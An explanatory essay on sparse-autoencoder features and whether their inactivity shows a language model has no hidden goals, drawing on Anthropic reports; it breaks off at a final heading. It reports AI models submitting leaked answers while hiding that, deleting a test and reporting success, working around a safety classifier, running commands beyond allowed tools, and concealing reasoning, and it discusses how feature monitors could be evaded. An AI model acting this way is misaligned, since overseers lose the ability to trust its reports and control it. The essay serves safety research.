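# Inactive deception features as evidence that an AI model has no hidden goals

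## What a feature is and what its inactivity could show

In research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a feature is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that represents something recognisable, such as a city, a kind of coding error or the act of lying. Researchers can search a model for features that represent deception, manipulation or concealment, and check whether any of them become active while the model works. An active feature gives them something to investigate. If they find no active ones, they sometimes treat this as evidence that the model has no hidden goals.

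Researchers worry that a model may have a hidden goal, an aim that shapes its behaviour and that it does not disclose. An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has such goals or other undesired dispositions. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit in which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had four teams examine a model it had trained to seek high scores and to deny doing so. This was a model organism, meaning a model that researchers have given a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues for looking inside models because, as they grow more capable, more of their reasoning may take place without appearing in the text they write, and reading that text would then catch fewer problems.

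### From activations to features

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The list has 4,096 entries in the version of Meta's Llama 2 that *RAVEL* (2024), a comparison of interpretability methods, examines. A single entry seldom has one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found an entry in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction. A direction is a fixed pattern across many of the numbers, and it can be present more or less strongly. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

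A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover these directions. Write x for the model's activations at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns x into a list f of feature values:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The offset b_dec is a fixed starting point from which the SAE measures every activation. Each row of the matrix W_enc works as a template for one feature, and the multiplication yields one score per feature, which is high when x lines up with the template. The numbers in b_enc shift each score up or down. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the feature values:

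x = W_dec f + b_dec + error

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies every direction by the value of its feature and adds the results to the offset. The reconstruction error is whatever this sum fails to reproduce. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) includes the error in the equation as a separate term, so the equation holds exactly however poor the SAE is. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leave out the subtraction of b_dec in the encoder, which makes no difference because b_enc can absorb the constant.

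Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make one quantity small, on average, over a great many tokens. In the version that Templeton and colleagues use, it is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and d_i the direction of feature i. The first term penalises error and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find. A feature for deception enters the dictionary, the full list of learned features, only if it helps to rebuild activations cheaply.

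The penalty on activity makes the features sparse. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest of which had about a million features, and in each SAE fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. More than 99.9 per cent were therefore at zero. Because almost any feature is inactive on almost any token, a zero is informative only where there was reason to expect the feature to be active.

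### A worked example

Suppose a model is so small that its activations at each token are three numbers, and an SAE for it has four features. The model is writing a recipe and has a hidden goal of steering users towards one brand of olive oil. The first two numbers represent ordinary content, and the third represents the goal.

Let x = (3.5, 1.5, 3) and b_dec = (0.5, 0.5, 1), so x − b_dec = (3, 1, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, let b_enc be zero and each template equal its feature's direction.

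| Feature | Direction | Label | Score | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | cooking | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | legal text | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | praise for the user | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | deception | −1 | 0 |

The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 1) = (3.5, 1.5, 1). The error, x minus this output, is (0, 0, 2). An auditor who reads the feature values learns that the text is about cooking and is somewhat flattering, and that the deception feature is at zero.

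All of that is correct, but none of it concerns the olive oil. The SAE has more features than the model has numbers, but no feature's direction has a component along the third axis, so the four feature values don't depend on the third number. If that number rises from 3 to 9, the error grows to (0, 0, 8) and the feature values stay the same. They also stay the same if it falls to 1, where the goal leaves no trace in the activations.

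The auditor can still measure the size of the error. Here it accounts for 4 of the 14 units of squared length in x − b_dec, or 29 per cent, which is reason for caution. *RAVEL* warns that, in general, the larger the reconstruction loss, the less faithful an SAE is to the model. But the auditor can't tell from the error's size whether the SAE missed a hidden goal or a detail of punctuation.

### Thresholds, labels and the choice of features

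In practice, "inactive" often means "below a threshold" rather than zero. If the second number in the example were 0.1 instead of 1.5, the deception feature would have the value 0.4, and whether it counted as active would depend on the auditors' threshold. Auditors have a reason to use a threshold. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and observed that rounding them to zero can make a feature respond more cleanly to its concept without adding much error.

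Some SAEs have a built-in cut-off, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes two such designs. JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps only the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero, so a deception feature can be zero just because k other features were stronger.

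Auditors may also set the threshold for inactivity afterwards, relative to other text. In its April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took each monitored feature's highest value in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Under this rule, a transcript can go unflagged even when a feature is well above zero.

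The SAE produces directions and values but does not label them. To label a feature, researchers first collect the texts on which it is most active; Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. Researchers can also compute which output tokens the feature's direction makes more likely. A language model then usually condenses this evidence into a short description. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well such descriptions fit the activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text).

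The inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes can suggest different labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) mentions a feature that promoted the words "loyal" and "faithful" but was active on tokens that included tool calls, formatting marks and seemingly random pieces of images.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between two ways a feature's label can be accurate. The label is specific if the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is active when the concept is present. An auditor who investigates an active deception feature relies on specificity, while one who is reassured by an inactive feature relies on sensitivity. A label can be specific without being sensitive. For example, a feature that responds only to lies about money would never raise a false alarm under the label "deception", but it would miss most deception.

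Steering is another way to check a feature's label. Researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and see how the model's behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Such experiments show that a feature can produce a behaviour. But the argument from inactivity relies on the behaviour not occurring without the feature, and amplifying the feature cannot establish that.

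A dictionary contains millions of features, so auditors watch only a few. To choose them for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, which are sets of texts that differ in whether the concept is present. Anthropic watched the features that separate the two sides of the pairs, along with others that researchers had found notable in earlier transcripts.

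For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a set of features hand-picked by its staff. It also inspected the ten features whose activity had risen most between stages of training, whatever their labels. The post *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* applies a similar comparison to a model before and after training on harmful data such as bad medical advice. It takes the difference between the two versions' average activations on the same prompts and identifies which SAE directions make up that difference. This method doesn't require guessing the right concept in advance, but it can only find features that changed.

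An active feature on the watch list is only a reason to investigate further. Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature was active because the model was reading about the feature's concept or writing fiction that involved it. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing about lies from lying when they discuss features for lying.

### Three claims that inactivity may be asked to support

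The narrowest claim is that a model was not being deceptive in one episode. The Mythos Preview system card, for example, describes a session in which the model was told not to read certain database records that held the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote a search query that was too broad and returned the answer. No concerning features were active as it wrote the query, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the query was an accident.

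The inference is stronger because features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active once the answer was on the screen. This shows that the dictionary contained features that respond to roughly this kind of misconduct, and that they did so in this session. However, a plan to find the answer through a deliberately careless search might activate different features from those active when the model uses it.

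A broader claim is that one version of a model is less misaligned than another, or at least no worse. Anthropic tracked hand-picked features for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and saw no substantial increase in the activity of the deception features during training. Drawing a conclusion about the versions themselves requires enough episodes to represent each one, comparable tasks, and features that mean the same thing in both. The last condition may not hold, since Anthropic found in its later work on Mythos Preview that the causal effects of individual features often changed over the course of training. Because the method detects differences between versions, it would also miss a goal that both share.

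The broadest claim is that the model has no hidden goal. Let D be the set of features under watch, T the set of tokens in the tested texts and θ the threshold. What the auditors have observed is that

f_i(x) < θ for every feature i in D and every token x in T.

The claim about the whole model covers any text the model may ever meet, not just T, and every direction in its activations, not just D, including those that the SAE leaves in the error. It also concerns goals rather than deception. The recipe writer with a stake in olive oil can recommend its brand a thousand times without making a false statement. An auditor could correctly find no lies in those sessions and still be wrong to conclude that the model has no hidden goal.

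Inactivity is informative only if a watched feature would have become active had the deception or the goal been present. Several conditions must hold for that. The model must represent the goal where the auditors look, which for Mythos Preview was a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The dictionary must contain a feature for the goal, and that feature's label must be good enough for the auditors to find it and watch it. The tested text must also engage the goal strongly enough to raise the feature's activation above the threshold. If any of these conditions fails, a model with a hidden goal can produce the same reading as a model without one.

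## The view that inactive features are supporting evidence

Inactive deception features can be evidence that a model has no hidden goal, though not proof, if inactivity is rarer in models with such a goal than in models without one. An auditor who finds no active deception features would then have reason to be less suspicious. How much less depends on how often those features are active when a model does deceive. Anthropic has drawn such inferences in several of its reports, about single episodes, changes during training and whole models.

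### How much inactivity can lower suspicion

Let m be the miss rate, here the share of deceptive episodes in which no watched feature is active. Let a be the false alarm rate, the share of honest episodes in which at least one is active. If the odds that an episode is deceptive are O before the auditor looks, then after the auditor finds no active feature they are

O × m / (1 − a)

Inactivity lowers the odds of deception whenever the miss rate, m, is smaller than 1 − a, where a is the false alarm rate. This means that inactivity is rarer in deceptive episodes than in honest ones. Suppose one episode in ten is deceptive, and the features miss 60 per cent of deceptive episodes and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest ones. An auditor who finds nothing should lower the probability of deception from 10 per cent to about 6.6 per cent, while one who finds an active feature should raise it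 to about 47 per cent. With these error rates, inactivity is only weak evidence against deception, even though activity is strong evidence for it. If the miss rate were 5 per cent, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 0.6 per cent.

The case for this view therefore depends on showing that concerning features are usually active when a model misbehaves. Anthropic examined training episodes and internal coding sessions in which earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview had taken destructive or overeager actions. It found that features indicating some awareness of danger or rule-breaking were often active during these actions. This is the kind of pattern the argument needs, although "often" doesn't give a miss rate, which is how frequently the features stay inactive during misbehavior.

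The most useful cases are those in which the model's text did not mention concealment, because they show that features can reveal something a reader of the text would miss. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated auditor, which simulated both the user and the model's search tool, gave the model invented news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model knew the user would not see these reports. It ignored them and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in interpretability based on what it had learned in training.

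Anthropic then examined the episode with an SAE of about three million features. A feature for prompt injections, which are instructions or false information planted in material that a model reads, was active on the search results. Just before the reply, features for ignoring prompt injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" became active. A feature for fake explanations was active as the reply went on. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the reports as planted and internally represented its silence about them as a form of concealment. When researchers had the model continue the transcript as a third party's written analysis, 12 of 30 samples raised the possibility that the reply was deceptive or uncooperative.

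In a second case, a safety classifier, which screens the model's actions, blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model accepted that the block was appropriate and then planned a workaround. It would leave the setting out, but include a place where the user could insert it at launch and a comment explaining how. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the comment, although the comment mentioned neither. Anthropic also read the activations with an activation verbalizer (AV), a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The AV's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, whether or not the model regarded this as wrong.

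If features can respond to unspoken concealment in these episodes, their inactivity in another episode is some evidence against concealment there. But these cases don't establish how strong that evidence is, because of how Anthropic came to examine them. In the Opus 4.5 case, researchers first noticed the auditor's transcript and then looked for features. To estimate how often features stay inactive during deception, they would need a set of episodes known to be deceptive, including any in which no feature was active.

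### The accidental query

The clearest example of treating inactive features as evidence is the Mythos Preview session in which an overly broad query returned the forbidden database records. Anthropic judged the query a probable accident because no concerning features were active while the model wrote it.

The model then deliberately submitted the leaked number as its own result without disclosing that it had seen the answer. It also widened the confidence interval, reasoning in its text that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so, in addition to the features for cheating and privileged information that had become active when the answer appeared.

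This later activity serves as a positive control for the earlier reading. A chemist who tests a water sample for lead may also test a sample known to contain lead. If the second test is positive, the chemist knows that a negative result on the first wasn't due to a dead reagent. In the Mythos Preview session, the model, SAE, layer and task stayed the same, and only a few steps separated the query from the misconduct. The later activity therefore rules out several explanations for the earlier inactivity, such as an SAE that didn't work on this version of the model, or features too weak to register in a long coding session.

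The control is imperfect because the two moments differed in more than the model's intentions. Once the model had seen the answer, it had privileged information, so a feature for having such information could become active whether or not the model had meant to find it. When the model adjusted the confidence interval, it was writing about how to look plausible, so the features for avoiding suspicion may have responded partly to its words. Even if the model had made its query careless on purpose, neither the answer nor such writing would have been present at that point to activate these features.

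A better comparison for the database query is a deliberate search that Anthropic describes, in which Mythos Preview looked through a computer's files for anything related to how its work would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search itself. This shows that a concerning feature can be active while the model is still looking for information that would help it cheat, which makes the absence of such a feature during the database query more informative. However, Anthropic found the search for grading criteria because the feature was active, and would not have found similar searches this way if the feature had stayed inactive.

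The rest of the session gives mixed support to the judgement that the model saw the answer by accident. The AV described the model's state with phrases such as "I accidentally saw the answer". But when the model argued in its text that its actions had been unintentional, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model regarded the explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. The two findings are compatible if the access was accidental and the excuse was for using the answer. The transcript also supports an accident, since the model was debugging an unrelated problem when it wrote the query, so the inactive features made an already plausible explanation more plausible.

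### The missing feature for graders

In another Mythos Preview episode, Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test that had been passing. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one, and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

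The instructions said that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so it presumably knew that something would grade its work, but its text never mentioned grading. The AV's output did on roughly 10 per cent of tokens, in phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". In the SAE, a feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active during the deletion, along with features suggesting that the model understood the action might be harmful or illegal, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the AV and suspected that the SAE had missed this awareness, perhaps because it was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

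These treatments of inactivity seem to conflict. When no concerning feature was active during the database query, Anthropic concluded that the model probably had no bad intention. But when no grader feature was active during the deletion, it concluded that the SAE had missed something. The grader case is evidence against the suspicion that researchers believe the SAE only when its readings suit them, because there Anthropic preferred the less comforting explanation.

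Both judgements are consistent with the rule that inactivity counts as evidence of absence unless other evidence indicates that the dictionary lacks the relevant feature. In the grader case, the AV's reports over many tokens and the mention of reward in the instructions were such evidence. In the database case, Anthropic reports nothing comparable from the moment of the query, and the later activity showed that the dictionary had features for related misconduct.

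But the rule is only as reliable as the other evidence. If nobody had run the AV on the episode with the deleted test, the same SAE readings would have suggested that the model broke a rule without thinking of a grader. Features for rule-breaking were active in that transcript, the same kind of positive control that made the database case persuasive, but they did not guarantee a feature for the neighbouring concept of a grader. Likewise, features for cheating and for possessing secret information do not guarantee a feature for planning to obtain that information by a convenient mistake. An auditor who accepts Anthropic's explanation of the grader case should therefore assume a somewhat higher miss rate in the database case too.

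The cases can also be reconciled if the SAE was right both times and the AV was wrong about the grader. Anthropic warns that the AV can invent details of the context, and instructions that mention a reward could lead it to invent a grader. Anthropic answers that when the AV mentions a concept consistently, especially at several positions in the text, this is solid evidence of something in the activations. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior.

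### Monitoring during training

Training produces too many episodes to examine each one by hand, so for Mythos Preview, Anthropic built an automated monitor that applied feature readings on a scale it had not tried before. The monitor covered deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task's grading) and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested).

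The monitor periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It flagged those in which a feature's peak value fell in the 99th percentile of the calibration set, and Claude sorted them into groups. Anthropic discarded the groups with innocent explanations, filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and had people review the most worrying ones.

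This procedure found real problems. In one flagged episode, Mythos Preview could not complete a task in a web browser, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands outside the tools it had been given. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active at the time. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represented as moral.

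The threshold affects what an unflagged transcript means. Each feature would flag about 1 per cent of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. If the monitor watched 50 independent features, about 39 per cent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, since 1 − 0.99^50 is about 0.39. Features overlap, so the actual share would be lower, but there would still be enough flags that they have to be sorted and filtered. A problem can be missed at those later stages even though a feature was active.

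The calibration set also makes it harder to draw conclusions from the absence of flags, because the threshold is relative and rises with the normal level of activity in that set. If the calibration transcripts came from a model that already had a hidden goal and pursued it everywhere, the corresponding feature would be high in all of them, and the monitor would treat that activity as normal. A relative threshold is therefore much better suited to finding unusual episodes than to ruling out a trait that is always present.

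Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitor had revealed, but it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal. Doing so could have made inactivity much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goals. If training penalised a model whenever a deception feature was active, the model could avoid the penalty by deceiving less or by deceiving in a way that left the feature inactive, and training would favour both equally. The feature would be active less often in either case, so auditors couldn't tell from the features alone whether the miss rate had risen sharply.

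The same reasoning explains why Anthropic did not reward or penalize the content of the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 writes before it answers during reinforcement learning. If it had, the model might have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning, which would have made the text much less useful for monitoring.

Fixing a faulty training task that the monitor flagged is a milder intervention than training against a feature, because it removes a cause of bad behaviour, while a penalty on the feature might remove only the sign of it. But if researchers repeatedly fix the problems the monitor detects, the problems that survive will tend to be those it can't detect. An unflagged training run at the end of this process is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been at the start.

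### A decline between two versions

A drop in a feature's activity between two versions of a model avoids one of the main weaknesses of plain inactivity. If the feature was active in the earlier version on the same test scenarios, the dictionary contains it, the auditors have found it, and the scenarios can activate it. Its later decline still needs an explanation, but the explanation can't be that the feature never existed.

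Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains the best example. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training version of the model and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions. It then compared an early post-training version with the final model on several sets of text, averaging each feature's activity over all tokens. The sets included honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone or sabotage research.

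Two features stood out among those that declined on the honeypots. Feature 18620 is active on the output of mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas. Feature 885177 is active on jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic says their decline suggests a real gain in alignment, achieved by inhibiting the model's representations of alternative, misaligned personas.

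Other parts of the comparison support the method. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents like those used in early training, so the decline was not just a general weakening of the SAE's readings on the final model. On prompts designed to elicit flattery, features for factual explanation became more active. Separate behavioural tests found that the model had become less sycophantic, so at least in that case the change in features matched a change in behaviour.

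However, the features for harmful personas may have declined because the final model more readily treated the honeypot scenarios as staged. In the same comparison, features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those that increased most. In experiments that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, Anthropic concluded that this awareness explained part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models on certain tests.

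The meaning of a change in feature activity also depends on whose text the features were responding to. For one set of honeypots, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so both versions processed identical text, and any change must lie in how the model represented it. For the others, the averages included the model's own replies. A version that writes fewer sinister replies would show less activity in features for sinister personas, so the decline would mostly reflect a difference that a behavioural test could already detect.

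Later work gives a reason to be cautious in interpreting any such decline. When Anthropic compared versions of Mythos Preview, it had difficulty finding a clear correlation between how steering a feature affected behaviour and how the feature's activity changed over post-training. If the same is true of Sonnet 4.5, a persona feature could become less active without the model becoming correspondingly less likely to act on what the feature represents.

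Anthropic also drew a more cautious inference from Sonnet 4.5. No feature for deception or secrecy appeared among the notable changes, and the company found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception. It said the experiments were "far from airtight" and could not conclusively rule deception out. The finding also depends partly on how the features are interpreted. One of the features that increased most is active on false statements and promotes words such as "fake" and "fraud", so under a different label it might have counted as evidence of deception. Anthropic took it as a sign that the model saw the scenarios as fake, which fits the model's growing tendency to remark that it was being tested.

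The flat trend in Claude Opus 4.5's deception features is weaker evidence than a decline would be. After the episode with the invented news reports, Anthropic looked for the same features in a random subset of training transcripts and found a similar pattern in a number of them. In one, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters without mentioning it, and internally represented this as holding back its true thoughts. The flat trend doesn't rule out this kind of concealment, since concealment that occurs at a steady rate produces no increase.

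### The weight of internal evidence in the risk reports

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gives the most explicit account of this view for claims about a whole model. It concerns the risk that the model might misuse its access to an organisation's systems in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Much of the argument is about "coherent misaligned goals", which are dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently across many kinds of situation while taking opportunities to hide them.

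Anthropic argues against such goals in Opus 4.6 by claiming that its training methods are unlikely to produce them, that its assessment of the model found no evidence of them, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. It regards none of these claims as sufficient alone. Investigations of the model's internals contribute to the second and third.

These investigations took several person-weeks and combined manual work with semi-automated tools. Anthropic considers it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think they would be likely to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts they did not cover. In terms of the formula above, Anthropic assumes a fairly low miss rate for broad goals and a high one for narrow goals. Both rates are expert judgements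 and have not been measured.

Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to make a definitive assessment by studying the model in isolation, and it compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a person. It relies instead on several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion, including the model's measured capabilities, its training and its similarity to earlier models. The internal investigations are one of seven considerations behind the claim that the model could not have undermined the assessment. Another is that Opus 4.6 still made careless mistakes, such as deleting files by accident, which suggests that it was too unreliable to keep a goal hidden through many tests.

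Internal evidence would be most valuable when auditors can learn the least from a model's behaviour. Anthropic considers a model so unwilling to risk discovery that it does nothing suspicious even after months of public use, in which case its good behaviour would be no evidence of good goals. The company argues mainly that models at the current level would be very unlikely to adopt this strategy without some intermediate failures that gave warning. It adds that it is "further reassured" by the limited internal investigation it had done on recent models such as Opus 4.5. Even in this case, Anthropic uses the absence of internal warning signs only to supplement an argument about what observers would have seen.

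The system cards give internal evidence a similar role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes SAE features and related methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour that the company "experimented" with. Automated behavioural audits assessed thousands of transcripts. In the cards for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the section on primary evidence covers behaviour. Analyses of the model's internals come later, often to explain conduct that had already attracted attention.

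Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all of the company's models, also rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". It lists security controls, monitoring and alignment audits as the main reasons the risk is low, and does not list evidence from the models' internals separately. That evidence affects the rating through the audits, where it can strengthen or weaken the conclusion that a model is not inclined towards sabotage.

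The reliability of that conclusion depends on the kind of sabotage. The *Sabotage Risk Report* considers eight ways in which Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe, and for each, Anthropic rates how far the model's apparent lack of inclination reduces the risk. The rating is strong for three that would require the model to misbehave with moderate or high frequency. It is moderate for the three that would require only a few harmful acts, such as inserting a hidden weakness into important code. Inactive features have the same limitation as good behaviour, because auditors have few chances to find a goal active if it rarely affects the model's actions.

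This shared limitation reduces the combined value of the two kinds of evidence. If behavioural tests and feature readings each missed a hidden goal 30 per cent of the time, both would miss it only 9 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they failed in the same cases because both relied on scenarios that never activated the goal. Feature readings add most when they can detect a goal that is active but does not show in behaviour, as happened with the unspoken concealment in the Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview transcripts, and they add little when the goal was not active during the tests.

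## The view that only a complete inventory would do, and the view that none is in reach

Anthropic uses inactive features as supporting evidence in its reports, which assumes that a partial dictionary of a model's features can help auditors judge the model's goals. Two other views give such a dictionary much less weight. One is that ruling out deception would take a complete inventory of the model's features. The other is that no such inventory is in reach, and that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, cannot reliably show that deception is absent. The people behind these views overlap. Anthropic's own researchers developed the argument for a complete inventory as a long-term hope. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who now argues the sceptical case, used to think interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

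### The argument from a complete list

In his 2021 call for research proposals, *Interpretability*, Chris Olah asked for work on reverse-engineering trained networks so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic paper, connects this aim to a complete list of features. Most of the paper concerns tiny networks whose features the researchers chose themselves, so they know the correct list. They write that they want confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and that it is unclear how anyone could show this. They consider listing every feature a promising approach because auditors could then make claims that begin "for every feature".

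In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains why safety needs claims of this form. Machine learning is usually concerned with averages over a known range of inputs, but a claim such as "a model will never lie" is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. Auditors can't try every input. They can't examine every internal state either, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of features. A model with only 100 features, each either on or off, could be in about 10^30 different states. But auditors would still have only 100 features to study, and if they could reason about each one separately, they might cover all the states at once.

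Applied to deception, the argument has four premises:

1. Whenever the model deliberately deceives its developers, at least one feature that stands for such deception is active.
2. The auditors have a list of all the model's features.
3. They have correctly identified the features on the list that stand for deceiving developers.
4. None of those features is ever active.

If auditors had a complete list of a model's deception features and found that none was ever active, it would follow that the model never deliberately deceives its developers. The conclusion doesn't follow from an incomplete list, however many features the auditors have checked, because a feature missing from the list could be active.

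The fourth premise is a problem even for auditors with a complete list of features, because the list doesn't show when each one will be active, and "ever" covers texts that nobody has tested. The premise is also probably false of any capable model. *Toy Models of Superposition* concedes in a footnote that proving a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour "isn't quite what we want", since a model that represents the world has to represent its unsavoury parts. Deception features should be active, for example, when a model reads a spy novel.

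The footnote suggests a claim about circuits instead. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them, which are numbers learned in training and then fixed. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas may activate one for Texas, which then combines with one for capitals to activate Austin. Auditors might be able to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its developers. This would also help with untested texts, because the weights stay the same whatever the model reads, so auditors could in principle learn from them what a circuit would do with any input. Olah adds that for small enough circuits, such questions become a matter of mathematical reasoning.

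### The premise that its supporters call unmet

The argument's supporters themselves say that nobody can yet meet the second premise for a large model, because of superposition. Without superposition, auditors could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations and search what remains for the next. This method fails with superposition. Suppose a layer uses two numbers to represent three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. Removing one direction leaves a single line, on which the other two features point in opposite directions and cancel out whenever they are equally active.

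*Toy Models of Superposition* considers three ways to get the full list: training models that have no superposition, finding the directions after training (as SAEs attempt to do), or combining the two. The researchers think each would work if a less capable model were acceptable, but that all three look very difficult for modern language models. One reason is that these models have many rare features. For example, they know about people who are not very well known, including some of the researchers, whose names probably occur less than once in a million tokens. A goal that matters only in rare circumstances could be just as hard to find.

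The paper also argues that understanding a model on a narrow set of inputs isn't enough, because a useful safety claim has to hold on all other inputs too. Auditors might understand the model fairly well on the narrow set, since features that occur together there often lie at right angles to each other.

Olah says the idea depends on solving both superposition and the difficulty of studying very large models, and calls it vague and highly speculative. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the list would be about 3 per cent complete at best. He adds that even knowing every concept and circuit would leave a gap between theory and practical use.

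Amodei's stated aim is weaker than Olah's "never". He hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and says Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. An auditor whose scan found nothing would still need to know how often the scan misses problems.

### A safety case without a complete list

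Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) explores how developers might manage without the missing premise. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models with dangerous capabilities, which in these sketches may include the ability to undermine their own safety tests. One sketch relies on interpretability. It is hypothetical, assumes the necessary experiments turn out well, and expresses its author's opinion rather than company policy.

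The imagined developers train SAEs on every layer of the model and list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model, which the developers have no reason to suspect, helps them find features for these concepts. They also look for features that activate when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave. They then monitor the selected features while the model is in use, and end the session if one of the most worrying activates.

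The developers test these features on three model organisms rather than assume that the features are the real units of the model's reasoning. At least one watched feature must be active in every instance of misbehaviour, and switching the watched features off must prevent the misbehaviour.

The sketch also proposes a limited substitute for completeness based on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in a specific context. The developers measure how many training examples are needed to plant a backdoor and how many examples of a feature an SAE needs to learn it. Suppose planting a backdoor takes 1,000 documents and learning its feature takes 100. A random tenth of the model's training text would contain about 100 of those documents, so the developers would train the SAE on somewhat more than a tenth. They expect a deliberately planted flaw to need fewer examples than one that arises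 naturally. If that is right, an SAE trained on enough text to learn the features of planted flaws should also learn those of natural ones.

The post describes several weaknesses in this plan. Missing features seem "hard to deal with", and the experiments might require an unreasonable number of features or samples. A feature for harmful plans may also be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, which would make it hard to use as an alarm. Whether a feature is dangerous may depend on the circuits it belongs to, and real misalignment may arise differently from the flaws in model organisms. The post concludes that none of its sketches fully succeeds.

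Even so, the sketch offers a more practical standard than a complete list of features. Developers would need to measure how often their detectors miss known cases of misbehaviour, instead of relying on expert judgement as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

### The difficulty of proving a negative

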